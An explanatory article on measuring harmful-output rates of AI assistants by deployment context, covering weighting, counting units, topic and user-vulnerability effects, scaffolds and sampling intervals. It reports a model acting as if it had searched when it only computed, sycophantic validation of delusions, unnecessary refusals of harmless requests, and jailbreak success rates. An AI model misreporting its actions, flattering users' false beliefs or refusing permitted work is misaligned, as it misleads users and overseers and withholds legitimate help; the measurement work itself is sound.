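# Harmful-output rates of AI assistants by deployment context, and how they combine into an overall rate

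## What is a harmful-output rate, and what does conditioning it on context mean?

A harmful-output rate is the share of an AI assistant's outputs that break its developer's rules or could hurt somebody, such as a suggested drug dose for someone who should be in hospital, or agreement with a delusion. Developers use the rate to compare a new model with its predecessor, and outside evaluators use it to compare companies. The share is small, but it can still affect many people, since more than one billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026).

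The rate also varies with how the model is used. A model that almost never produces harmful output when helping with spreadsheet formulas may do so far more often when talking with a user in crisis, and a single rate for all uses cannot show that difference. Conditioning the rate on context means computing it separately for each kind of use.

### What goes into a rate

To calculate a harmful-output rate, researchers must choose an output to examine, a judge to label it, a unit of counting and a population of uses. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports 35.2 cases of "calculator hacking" per 100,000 in live ChatGPT traffic for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, meaning that the model does arithmetic in its browser tool while behaving as if it had run a search. The output was the last assistant turn of each sampled conversation, so the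 rate is a share of turns. The judge was another language model, GPT-5 Thinking, working from a fixed grading prompt. The population included only users who let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models, and excluded Temporary Chats, employees, Enterprise customers, the API, the coding product Codex and any conversation with an attached file. Changing any of these choices could change the rate for the same model.

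In practice, "harmful" means whatever the judge is instructed to look for. In an addendum to the GPT-5 system card, the document that reports the model's safety tests, OpenAI used language models as judges and a metric called "not_unsafe", which checks for output that company policy disallows. For *TAF-MED*, Jamil and Schmitt (2026) wrote 500 three-turn scenarios in which a user with a serious condition announces a plan to treat it alone and asks for medication, and ran eight models through all of them. Their judge made a finer distinction and could label a reply safe, leaky (relevant drug information, but nothing to act on) or unsafe (guidance the user could act on). Of the 4,000 conversations, 71.6% contained an unsafe reply. If leaky replies also count as harmful, the figure is 78.7%.

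The judge's labels are also only a proxy for the standard it applies. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats a measured rate as an estimate of the share of outputs that truly meet the criterion, and the judge as an often imperfect instrument. A yes-or-no label also gives a mild lapse the same weight as a lethal one. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are mostly fixed sets of test prompts, and found that 79% relied on pass-fail proportions. It recommends calling such a proportion an "empirical rate" rather than a probability, because it measures resistance to specific prompts.

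### From contexts to an overall rate

A context is the set of circumstances in which the assistant answers, including the topic, the user's situation, the product, and the conversation so far. An analyst sorts contexts into classes using only what comes before the reply, because if a harmful reply could move an output into the "sensitive" class, the harmful-output rate in that class would go up by definition.

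The context mix, w(c), is the share of all use that falls in context c. Health, for instance, accounts for more than 5% of ChatGPT messages, as The Decoder's *More than five percent of ChatGPT messages worldwide are about health* reported from OpenAI's data. The conditional rate, r(c), is the share of outputs within context c that are harmful. The overall rate, R, is the share of all outputs that are harmful, and it is the sum over contexts of one times the other:

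R = Σ w(c) × r(c)

A hypothetical model is used in two contexts. Ordinary use accounts for 99% of its outputs, of which 10 per 100,000 are harmful. Sensitive use accounts for the remaining 1%, of which 1,000 per 100,000 are harmful.

| Context | w(c) | r(c), per 100,000 | w(c) × r(c), per 100,000 | Share of harmful outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 10 | 9.9 | 49.7% |
| Sensitive | 1% | 1,000 | 10.0 | 50.3% |
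| All use | 100% | | R = 19.9 | 100% |

The overall rate, R, is 19.9 per 100,000, which is twice the rate in the ordinary context and a fiftieth of the rate in the sensitive one. The last column gives each context's share of the harmful outputs, w(c) × r(c) divided by R, which depends on both the mix and the conditional rates. Half of the harmful outputs come from the sensitive context, which makes up 1% of use. Halving the rate in either context would lower R by about 5 per 100,000.

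The sum is correct only if every output falls into exactly one context, and real categories often overlap. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.05% contain indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.03% suggest heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. A footnote adds that some messages show more than one kind of risk. The three shares sum to 0.09%, but the true combined share could be as low as 0.05% if the two smaller groups fell entirely within the largest. A harmful reply to a message in two groups would count twice in R. Using a separate class for each combination, or a rule for which label takes priority, prevents this.

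The classes must also cover all use. OpenAI's three categories leave out more than 99.9% of messages, so calculating R requires another class for the rest. Leaving out ordinary use would omit 9.9 of the invented model's 19.9.

Analysts choose how narrowly to define the classes, and a conditional rate is still an average over everything in its class. Some topics can count much more than others in that average, as they do in HealthBench, a test set of 5,000 health conversations. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable*, a 2026 article on RAND's site, identified 332 mental health conversations in the set. Postpartum depression made up 26.8% of them, suicidal crisis 4.5% and psychosis 0.9%. An average score for "mental health" on that set therefore gives postpartum depression about six times the weight of suicidal crisis.

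### Turns, conversations or people

OpenAI's 2025 figures also show how much the unit of counting matters, because the company reported each share both for people active in a given week and for messages.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 7 |
| Suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 3 |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 5 |

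A single qualifying message in a week puts a user in the first column, but that user's ordinary messages still count toward the message total. The ratio is the average user's weekly messages divided by the flagged messages per affected user. For example, it would be 7 if the average user sent 35 messages a week and each affected user sent five flagged ones. Because the 0.01% figure is rounded, the actual ratio could be well above or below 7. In the suicide row, the criteria also differ, since OpenAI counted only explicit indicators for users but explicit or implicit ones for messages. Using the same criterion for both would probably widen the gap.

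The same shares amount to large numbers of people. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculates that, with 800 million weekly users, about 560,000 people show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million show suicidal indicators. With one billion users, the same shares would mean 700,000 and 1.5 million people. It is unclear whether the shares have changed. OpenAI warned in 2025 that its estimates might change materially, and its next detailed post on the subject, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), has no new ones.

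All of these figures are context shares, w(c), not rates of harm. For r(c) in live traffic, OpenAI published only relative changes: responses that fell short of its desired behaviour dropped by 65% on psychosis and mania, 65% on suicide and self-harm, and about 80% on emotional reliance. Its absolute scores, 91% to 97% compliant, come from deliberately hard test conversations, and the company cautions that error rates there do not represent average traffic. So an outsider cannot compute w(c) × r(c) for any of the three contexts. Even with a per-message r(c), the calculation would need the per-message share, because using the user share for psychosis and mania would make that context's contribution to R seven times too large.

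Harmful outputs change with the unit as well. If each turn has the same chance p of a harmful output, and the turns are independent, then all n turns of a conversation pass with probability (1−p)^n, and at least one fails with probability

1 − (1−p)^n

If turns are independent, the invented model's sensitive rate of 1% per turn means that 9.6% of ten-turn conversations contain at least one harmful output, rising to 39.5% at fifty turns and 63.4% at a hundred. At its ordinary rate, about 1% of hundred-turn conversations do. Reported scores are therefore easy to misread. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, OpenAI's newer models followed policy in roughly 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, against 86% for an earlier model. Over ten independent responses, the chance of at least one breach would be about 10% for the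 newer models and 78% for the earlier one.

Real turns are not independent, though. In Jamil and Schmitt's data on eight models, 26.4% of first replies, 63.0% of second replies and 53.1% of third replies were unsafe. If turns were independent, 87% of conversations would contain an unsafe reply, but only 71.6% did, because unsafe replies cluster in the same conversations. This clustering also occurs within a single model. For GPT-5.4, the formula gives 88%, but the actual figure was 74.2%. Among conversations with a safe first reply and no unsafe second reply, only 16.6% had an unsafe third reply, compared with 53.1% of all conversations.

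Other kinds of dependence raise the risk as a conversation goes on. In the adversarial tests of *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), nearly all replies were safe in the opening turns, but only about 45% were safe by the eleventh. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes a milder version in the company's own product, where safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions. Earlier messages can also change what a later one means. OpenAI notes that a request that looks ordinary alone may be dangerous after signs of distress, even when those signs came in a separate conversation. A value of p measured on opening turns can therefore be far too low for the fortieth turn.

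Two results hold even when turns are not independent. First, the chance of at least one unsafe turn is at most the sum of the per-turn chances, a bound that *TRACE* (2026) applies to conversations. For fifty turns at 1% each, that chance is at most 50%. For the medication scenarios the sum is over 100%, so the bound is useless. Second, replacing p with a hazard h(t), the chance of a failure at turn t given none before, gives an exact answer. The chance of at least one failure is then 1 minus the product of (1−h(t)) over all turns. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) uses hazards to study when models first give a wrong answer under pressure, and the same calculation works for harmful answers.

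Which model looks safer can depend on the unit counted. Jamil and Schmitt found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unsafe less often than GPT-5.4 Mini on first replies (25.8% against 33.8%), but more often when counted by conversation (97.2% against 80.8%).

### Attack success rates

Much published evidence on harmful outputs comes from red teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into bad behaviour and report an attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues define this rate as an estimate of the chance that an attack succeeds, given a stated distribution of harmful prompts, success criterion and set of conditions for the attacker. In the notation above, it is r(c) where the context c is that somebody sends an attack of this kind. That context is rare in deployment. If 40% of attacks succeeded and one message in 100,000 were such an attack (both numbers are invented), attacks would add 0.4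 per 100,000 to the overall rate. One successful attack could do much more harm than an ordinary lapse, but R doesn't measure severity.

Attack success rates are also hard to compare when their units differ. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a comparison in which Huang and colleagues reported 89% success for their own attack method and 31% for a rival. The 89% was based on the most promising of 392 responses to each prompt, and the 31% on a single response. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. The independence formula is sound here because each response is generated separately from the same prompt. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) therefore asks evaluators to state whether a percentage counts responses or requests with at least one success. It also asks them to state how they averaged, because weighting every category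 equally implies a different context mix from weighting every request equally.

A benchmark's attack context may also differ from the one found in deployment. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compared the prompts of two public attack sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from a public collection of real chats. On a word-based measure, similarity was 0.18 among the benchmark prompts and 0.057 between those prompts and the real queries. A clean benchmark result therefore supports a conclusion about deployment only with a further assumption that links the two. The benchmark prompts might still resemble real attacks, but checking that would require a large public corpus of such attacks, and the paper identifies none.

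Tests built around crises are conditional in the same way. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, simulated over 50,000 conversations between users in mental health crises and 77 model variants, so its results apply to a context that accounts for well under 1% of messages, according to OpenAI's figures. MentalHealthBench, OpenAI's newer test set, is broader, but emergencies still make up 28.3% of its cases. OpenAI warns that the test set's topics do not appear in the proportions found in ChatGPT, as Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* reports. Converting any such score into an overall rate requires a measured w(c), and the weight can matter more than the score. When Yu and colleagues combined benchmark failure rates with real-world prevalence, systems with similar scores differed by an order of magnitude in implied risk.

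## How much does the rate differ from one context to another?

The rate can differ more than tenfold between topics, and it also changes with the user's circumstances and the software around the model. The measured size of these differences depends on which harm the judge looks for and how severe a case must be to count.

### Topic

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1,499,397 consumer conversations held on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. Anthropic, which makes Claude and employs two of the four authors, also published a summary with charts.

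The harm was "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. In reality distortion, the user ends up with false beliefs. In value judgment distortion, the assistant's moral judgments replace the user's own. In action distortion, the user hands over personal decisions to the assistant, for example by sending a partner a message that it wrote.

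A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations irrelevant to these harms, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user showed malicious intent. It kept 110,233 conversations, or 7.35%. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded each of these as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. For reality distortion, "severe" means that the assistant confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information, and "moderate" means that it validated a questionable belief or did not challenge a misperception.

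| Kind of distortion potential | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Including moderate cases raises the rate to 0.48%, and including mild ones as well raises it to roughly 2.2%. The threshold also changes which kind of harm looks most common, since action distortion is the rarest kind at the severe level but the most common at the moderate and mild levels. On 50 conversations that people had also graded, Opus 4.5 chose the same level as they did 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time, so errors at the boundaries between levels could shift these rates noticeably.

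These are rates of potential harm. Sharma and colleagues also found signs that the user had adopted a false belief, in 0.048% of conversations, or regretted an action, in 0.018%. They think both figures are probably lower bounds, because people who regret a message rarely return to the same chat to say so.

The published rates by topic use a broader measure, the share of conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds, so they are not comparable with the 1-in-1,300 figure. The values below are approximate readings from Anthropic's charts and cover nine of its eleven topics.

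| Topic | Moderate or severe potential | Signs of actual distortion | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationships and lifestyle | 9.5% | 0.57% | under 8% |
| Society and culture | 6.2% | 0.65% | under 8% |
| Healthcare and wellness | 5.6% | 0.34% | under 8% |
| Legal and government | 3% | under 0.1% | under 8% |
| Business and finance | 1.2% | under 0.1% | 26% |
| Education and career | under 1% | under 0.1% | 38% |
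| Science and technology | under 1% | under 0.1% | 17% |
| Creative arts | under 1% | under 0.1% | 14% |
| Software development | near 0% | under 0.1% | 40% |

The text of the paper gives a lower figure for relationships, about 8%. Sharma and colleagues counted 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential, 7,883 with value judgment distortion potential and 13,172 with action distortion potential. The overall rate would be 0.9% if the two smaller groups fell entirely within the largest, and 1.9% if no conversation belonged to two groups. Across both relationship figures, relationship conversations therefore carry this kind of risk between four and eleven times as often as the average conversation.

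The near-zero rate for software is partly a result of the study's design. The filter removed purely technical conversations before Opus 4.5 could grade them, and the grading instructions exclude task failures such as incorrect code. An assistant that consistently wrote insecure code would still score close to zero. The figure shows that coding conversations rarely distort a user's beliefs or values, but a study of faulty code could rank the topics in the opposite order.

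The high rate for relationships also reflects what users ask for. Opus 4.5 graded value judgment and action distortion largely by how much the user delegated to the assistant, so a severe case is one in which the user "systematically outsources moral judgment". In these conversations, users themselves nearly always asked for the verdict or the script. A different assistant with the same users might have a lower rate, but part of the gap between relationships and software would probably remain.

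### Why the topic rates cannot be weighted and added

The formula for the overall rate does not work for these topics, because they overlap. The five largest shares alone add up to about 135%, so many conversations must have more than one topic label. A request for help with a coding test for a job application, for example, could count under both software and career.

An invented example shows how large the error can be. Of 10,000 conversations, 1,000 are labeled "relationships" and 1,000 are labeled "health", including 500 that have both labels. The other 8,500 are about software. Eighty conversations are harmful, and all of them are among the 500 with both labels.

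The true overall rate is 80 in 10,000, or 0.8%. Relationships and health each have a 10% share of conversations and a harmful-output rate of 8%, so each contributes 0.8%. The sum is 1.6% because every harmful conversation has both labels and is counted twice. Dividing by the total of the shares, 105%, only lowers the result to 1.52%, because harmful conversations have more labels on average than harmless ones. If they had fewer, the same correction would give a result that was too low.

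Each topic's rate is still valid for the conversations with that label. But a conversation with two labels counts towards both topics' rates, which makes those rates more similar.

### The rise from late 2024 to late 2025

Claude.ai conversations are stored only for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in a different sample. Users had rated these 563,612 conversations, from October 2024 to November 2025, with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Using the same grading prompts, they found that moderate or severe potential rose over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025.

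People choose which conversations to rate, and the ones they choose are not typical of all use. By November 2025, about 1 in 20 rated conversations showed mild reality distortion potential, compared with 1 in 60 in the general sample a month later. The rated sample is therefore a poor guide to the level across Claude.ai, and its trend is informative only to the extent that people's rating habits stayed the same.

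A change in topics explains only part of the rise. The six riskiest topics all grew as a share of rated conversations, while software's share shrank, but the rate also rose within those six topics.

Sharma and colleagues could not distinguish between the remaining explanations. The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it built up gradually over several months. Signs of vulnerability among users also rose. Users may have become more willing to talk about their troubles, or more vulnerable users may have started to leave ratings. Better models could also have caused the rise indirectly, because if fewer people complain about basic mistakes, sensitive conversations make up a larger share of the remaining feedback.

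Anthropic adds that sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user, has been declining across generations of its models. Since sycophantic validation was the most common mechanism of reality distortion, this is some evidence against the idea that newer models behave worse, but it is not decisive because average sycophancy could fall while the extreme cases persisted.

Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs up than the rest, so an increase in the sample's overall share of thumbs up would bias the measured rate upward even if nothing else changed. In the monthly figures, that overall share grew from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.6% in November 2025. Even if every conversation with moderate or severe potential had received a thumbs up, this growth would have raised the measured rate by only about a tenth (83.6 / 75.7). A change in who leaves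 ratings at all could have a much larger effect, which can't be detected from the ratings themselves.

A developer who looked for this harm mainly in complaints would miss much of it, because the users at risk were often pleased with the conversation. Users who showed signs of having adopted a false belief also gave more thumbs up than average. Approval fell below average only where users showed signs of distorted value judgments or actions, and those signs often included regret.

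### The user's circumstances

Context includes the user's state as well as the topic. Sharma and colleagues also graded the user's state, and found severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about 1 in 300 conversations. The more severe the vulnerability, the more often the conversation had disempowerment potential. The same was true of dependence on the assistant, and mostly true of emotional attachment and treating the assistant as an authority. But the judge graded all of these from the whole conversation, including the assistant's replies. The replies may therefore have caused some of the attachment, in which case it is not strictly part of the context.

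Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (*Safe for Whom?*, 2025) avoided this problem by holding the reply constant and changing only what the judge knew about the user. They took common questions about health and personal finance from Reddit posts, reworded them so that anybody could have asked them, and put them to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of users with low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, chronic illness and isolation. The judge, OpenAI's language model o3, then rated each reply from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once without a profile and once with each profile.

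Without a profile, the replies scored about 5, or "safe". For users with low vulnerability, the score was 5 to 6. For users with medium vulnerability, the finance score was about the same as without a profile, and the health score was about one point lower. For users with high vulnerability, the score fell to 3, or "somewhat unsafe", with all three models and in both subjects.

The replies were identical, so the lower scores reflect a different standard of harm. For instance, advice to put all spare cash into paying off a credit card may suit someone with savings but leave someone without savings unable to pay the rent. A conditional rate can therefore be higher for one group because the assistant gives that group worse answers, or because the same answers do the group more harm. A judge who reads only the conversation can detect worse answers but will miss extra harm that depends on facts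 the user never mentioned.

Averaging can also hide this error. In finance, a judge that was not given user profiles was slightly too strict for users with low vulnerability and much too lenient for those with high vulnerability. If most users have low vulnerability, the overall score could be nearly right even though the score for highly vulnerable users is badly wrong.

To test how much it would help if users told the assistant about their situation, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts about the user to each question and collected new replies. They asked professionals which facts mattered most for safe advice, and regular users of language models which facts they would be most likely to disclose. Using one group's choices rather than the other's made no significant difference, since the two groups largely picked the same facts. For highly vulnerable users, the added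 facts raised the safety score from 3 to almost 4, which was still about a point below the score from a judge who did not see the user's profile.

The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. One judge, o3, gave all the ratings, and nobody compared them with ratings from clinicians or financial advisers. Agreement across three models therefore does not rule out that o3 gives lower scores to almost any advice when the prompt says the user is vulnerable. The scores are also averages on a scale, so they cannot be converted into a share of harmful replies. An average of 3 could come from uniformly mediocre advice or from a mixture of good and dangerous advice, and these would give very different values of r(c).

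### The product around the model

Most safety tests send a question straight to the model, but many products put the model inside a scaffold, which is software that decides what text the model receives, how often to call it and what to do with its answers. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared direct questions with three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model reasons in steps and can use simple tools. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the draft answer before the final version. In map-reduce, the model splits the task into smaller questions, answers each separately and combines the results.

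Gringras ran six models from early 2026 in all four configurations, on tests of social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and correct refusal. The analysis used 60,112 of the 62,808 records. Most of the excluded records were 2,000 sycophancy answers from the wrong version of Gemini, so the sycophancy results cover only five models.

Averaged over models and tests, 24.1% of answers to direct questions were unsafe, compared with 24.9% under ReAct, 25.0% under the multi-agent scaffold and 31.4% under map-reduce. The increase under map-reduce was 7.3 percentage points, or about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

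That average depends on how many questions each test contributed. Map-reduce worsened scores by 19.3 points on truthfulness and about 8 on bias, left sycophancy almost unchanged, and improved the refusal score by 8.4 points. The truthfulness and bias tests had about 800 questions each, and the others 500. If all four tests had equal weight, the average loss would be a little under 5 points. Neither set of weights matches the mix of contexts in a real product.

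A model's score can also improve even when the model does more harm. The refusal test contains 375 harmless requests that a model should answer and 125 unsafe ones that it should refuse, so a model can raise its score a lot by refusing fewer harmless requests. GPT-5.2 improved this way under map-reduce, where its unnecessary refusals fell from 57.1% to 37.1%. But the share of unsafe requests that Llama 4 failed to refuse tripled, from 5.6% when asked directly to 16.8% under map-reduce.

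Much of the map-reduce effect seems to come from the scaffold changing the question. Three of the four tests are multiple choice, and the answer options usually get lost when the scaffold splits a question into smaller ones. Gringras put the options back in a separate run of 200 bias and truthfulness questions, which recovered 91% of the loss for Claude Opus 4.6, 66% for DeepSeek V3.2, 63% for Mistral Large 2 and 40% for GPT-5.2, but none of it for Llama 4.

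The format of the answer matters even without a scaffold that splits up the question. Gringras gave five models 220 matched questions in multiple-choice and open formats. The open format raised the share of safe answers by 4.8 percentage points for bias, 5.7 for truthfulness and 19.6 for sycophancy. For bias, this was a sevenfold change in the rate of harm, as unsafe answers fell from 5.7% to 0.8%. Some of the difference between formats may come from the scoring, because a program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model scored the open ones.

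The sycophancy results show most clearly how an average over models can mislead. In this test, a user expresses views and then asks an opinion question. The model passes if it does not choose the answer the user would like. The table gives the share of questions each model passed.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
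| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

With the scaffold, Opus 4.6 did much worse and Llama 4 much better on the same questions, although the average change was only +0.4 points. A company choosing by the direct scores would pick Opus 4.6, but under map-reduce GPT-5.2's pass rate is 13.6 points higher. The ranking also depends on the answer format. On the matched questions, GPT-5.2 did best in multiple choice and Opus 4.6 did best in the open format.

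This kind of cancellation also helps explain why the type of scaffold accounted for only 0.5% of the variation in results, while the choice of test accounted for 15.1%. Gringras estimated the reliability of a single combined safety score at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.88. The combined score could therefore be useless or quite good, which makes it a weak basis for deciding whether to release a model.

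### From benchmark to deployment

None of these percentages is a rate of harm in deployment. When asked directly, the five models failed the sycophancy test on 66% of questions. Sharma and colleagues found reality distortion potential of any severity in only about 2% of live Claude.ai conversations. The two figures concern different behaviours, models and judges, but much of the gap is probably due to the choice of questions, since every question in the sycophancy test pressures the model to agree and most everyday requests don't.

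A benchmark score could not show what happens to somebody who follows a model's advice, even if it were combined with a measured mix of deployment contexts. Gringras does not establish that either the open format or the lettered-option format predicts behaviour in deployment, though the open format may look closer to real use because people seldom give a chat assistant lettered options.

Scaffolds with the same name can have very different effects. On 50 bias questions, Gringras's own map-reduce scaffold lowered DeepSeek V3.2's accuracy by 28 points, while a map-reduce chain built with LangChain, a widely used framework, lowered it by 4 points. In the LangChain version, each step still had access to the original question. Fifty questions are too few for a precise comparison, but a developer who wants the rate for a particular product has to test that product.

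## How is the rate in each context estimated from real conversations?

An analyst draws a random sample of traffic, assigns each sampled output to a context, and has a judge label it as harmful or not. The estimate of r(c) is the number of harmful outputs in context c divided by the number of sampled outputs in c. It needs an interval to show how much it could be off by chance. The analyst then multiplies each r(c) by the context's weight w(c) and adds the results to get the overall rate R. Because harmful outputs are rare, even a sample of 100,000 may contain only about twenty, so much of the method is aimed at getting more information from the same number of labels.

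### The precedent on social media

Social media companies measured harm this way before AI developers did, and they call the result "prevalence". Meta defines it as the estimated share of content views on Facebook or Instagram that were of content that broke its rules. Meta counts views rather than posts because a post might reach nobody or a million people. An assistant's reply usually has one reader, so this distinction matters much less for AI outputs.

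The number of removed posts doesn't show how common harmful posts are. As *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) points out, removals of hate speech can rise because there is more hate speech, because moderators catch more of it, or because the rules changed. The article lists only Facebook, YouTube and Snap as platforms that published prevalence figures. An AI developer that counts only complaints or blocked replies likewise can't tell whether a rise in either means that harmful outputs have become more common.

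Human reviewers have labelled Meta's samples, and sometimes two people labelled each item and a third settled disagreements. According to *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta's next reports will reflect the use of AI tools in this measurement.

### A uniform sample

In a uniform sample, every output has the same chance of selection. Williams and colleagues sampled user turns from ChatGPT traffic this way. Sampling conversations and labelling one random turn from each under-represents turns from long conversations, because a turn in a fifty-turn conversation is one-fiftieth as likely to be selected as the only turn in a one-turn conversation. Weighting each labelled turn by the number of turns in its conversation corrects this.

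The invented model from earlier produces 10 harmful outputs per 100,000 in ordinary use and 1,000 per 100,000 in sensitive use. A uniform sample of 100,000 outputs would contain about 99,000 ordinary and 1,000 sensitive ones, with about ten harmful outputs in each context. If the judge finds exactly ten in each, the estimates per 100,000 are:

| Context | Harmful / sampled | Estimated r(c) | Exact 95% interval | Jeffreys 95% interval |
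|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 / 99,000 | 10.1 | 4.8 to 18.6 | 5.2 to 17.9 |
| Sensitive | 10 / 1,000 | 1,000 | 481 to 1,831 | 515 to 1,767 |

In both contexts, the upper limit of the exact interval is almost four times the lower limit. The two estimates have about the same relative precision, even though one sample is 99 times larger, because relative precision depends mostly on the number of harmful outputs. The sample shows clearly that sensitive use is riskier but gives only a rough idea of either rate. The overall estimate is 20 per 100,000, with an exact interval of 12.2 to 30.9. Weighting the two rates by the sample's own context shares gives the same estimate as dividing 20 by 100,000.

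The exact interval is also called the Clopper-Pearson interval. Its lower limit is the rate at which 2.5% of samples would contain ten or more harmful outputs, and its upper limit is the rate at which 2.5% would contain ten or fewer. The interval covers the true rate in at least 95% of samples, whatever that rate is. This guarantee makes the interval wider, and *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) derives formulas for the extra width and the extra sample size it requires.

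The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. The starting distribution over possible rates is Beta(½, ½), which becomes Beta(k + ½, n − k + ½) after k harmful outputs out of n. The interval is the middle 95% of this updated distribution. The distribution's mean is (k + ½)/(n + 1), which Williams and colleagues use as a smoothed rate so that a category with no observed cases does not get a predicted rate of zero.

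Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, recommend either the Jeffreys interval or the Wilson interval for small samples. Sharma and colleagues used the Wilson interval for their Claude.ai rates. The textbook interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is less reliable. For ten harmful outputs in 1,000 it gives 383 to 1,617 per 100,000, which is too low at both ends, and for zero harmful outputs it has no width. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against this kind of interval for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points. Even 1,000 outputs can be too few when only ten of them are harmful.

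When the judge finds no harmful outputs in a sample of n outputs, the "rule of three" gives an upper limit of about 3/n for the rate. This is the rate r at which 5% of samples would contain no harmful outputs, so (1 − r)^n = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 3/n because −ln(0.05) is very close to 3. A sample of 1,000 sensitive outputs with no harmful ones is therefore compatible with a rate of 300 per 100,000, thirty times the rate in ordinary use. The rule gives a one-sided limit, and the two-sided exact interval has a slightly higher upper limit, about 3.7/n.

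Meta also publishes only an upper limit when a violation is too rare for a precise estimate. Its example is a limit of 0.04% of views for terrorist propaganda. Finding no violations in a uniform random sample of 7,500 views would give that limit.

Small counts also make real models hard to compare. Williams and colleagues report unsafe self-harm outputs at rates of 5.0 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 3.7 for GPT-5.4. That is roughly 10 outputs in a sample of about 200,000 conversations and 26 in a sample of about 700,000. The exact confidence intervals are about 2.4 to 9.2 and 2.4 to 5.4 per 100,000, so the apparent fall of a quarter could easily be due to chance.

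Discovering a new kind of misbehaviour takes more cases than estimating the rate of a known one, because someone has to notice the pattern. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would catch any new behaviour that occurred at least ten times in the sample. In 700,000 conversations, a behaviour with a true rate of 2.9 per 100,000 would have about a 99.5% chance of occurring that often.

### Drawing more from the risky contexts

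In a uniform sample, 99% of the invented model's labels go to ordinary use. In stratified sampling, the analyst draws a separate random sample from each context and chooses its size. Meta does this for some violations. For example, if they were more common in Groups than in Feed, it would sample views in Groups at a higher rate. The analyst uses the weights w(c) to correct for the uneven sampling when calculating R.

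The best sizes depend on how much each context adds to the uncertainty in R. The variance of the estimate is

Var(R) = Σ w(c)² × σ(c)² / n(c)

where n(c) is the number of labels in context c and σ(c) = √(r(c) × (1 − r(c))) is the standard deviation of a harmful-or-not label. One more label in context c reduces the variance by about w(c)²σ(c)²/n(c)². If this reduction were larger in one context than in another, moving a label there would improve the estimate. The best allocation makes the reductions equal, which means that n(c) must be proportional to w(c) × σ(c). Statisticians call this Neyman allocation.

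For the invented model, w(c) × σ(c) is 0.0099 in ordinary use and 0.000995 in sensitive use, so the sensitive context gets 9.1% of the labels instead of 1%. The harmful-output rate is a hundred times higher in sensitive use, but a sensitive output is only about ten times as likely to be sampled as an ordinary one, because σ grows roughly with the square root of the rate when the rate is small. The table compares three ways to allocate 100,000 labels, with standard errors given per 100,000 outputs.

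| Design | Sensitive outputs labelled | Error of ordinary rate | Error of sensitive rate | Error of R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1,000 | 3.2 | 315 | 4.5 |
| Neyman | 9,133 | 3.3 | 104 | 3.4 |
| Equal split | 50,000 | 4.5 | 44 | 4.4 |

A uniform sample would need about 168,000 labels to match the precision that Neyman allocation gives for R. The equal split estimates R about as well as the uniform sample, and it estimates the sensitive rate seven times more precisely. The equal split may therefore be better for a developer who cares mainly about people in crisis, though it is not the best design for estimating R.

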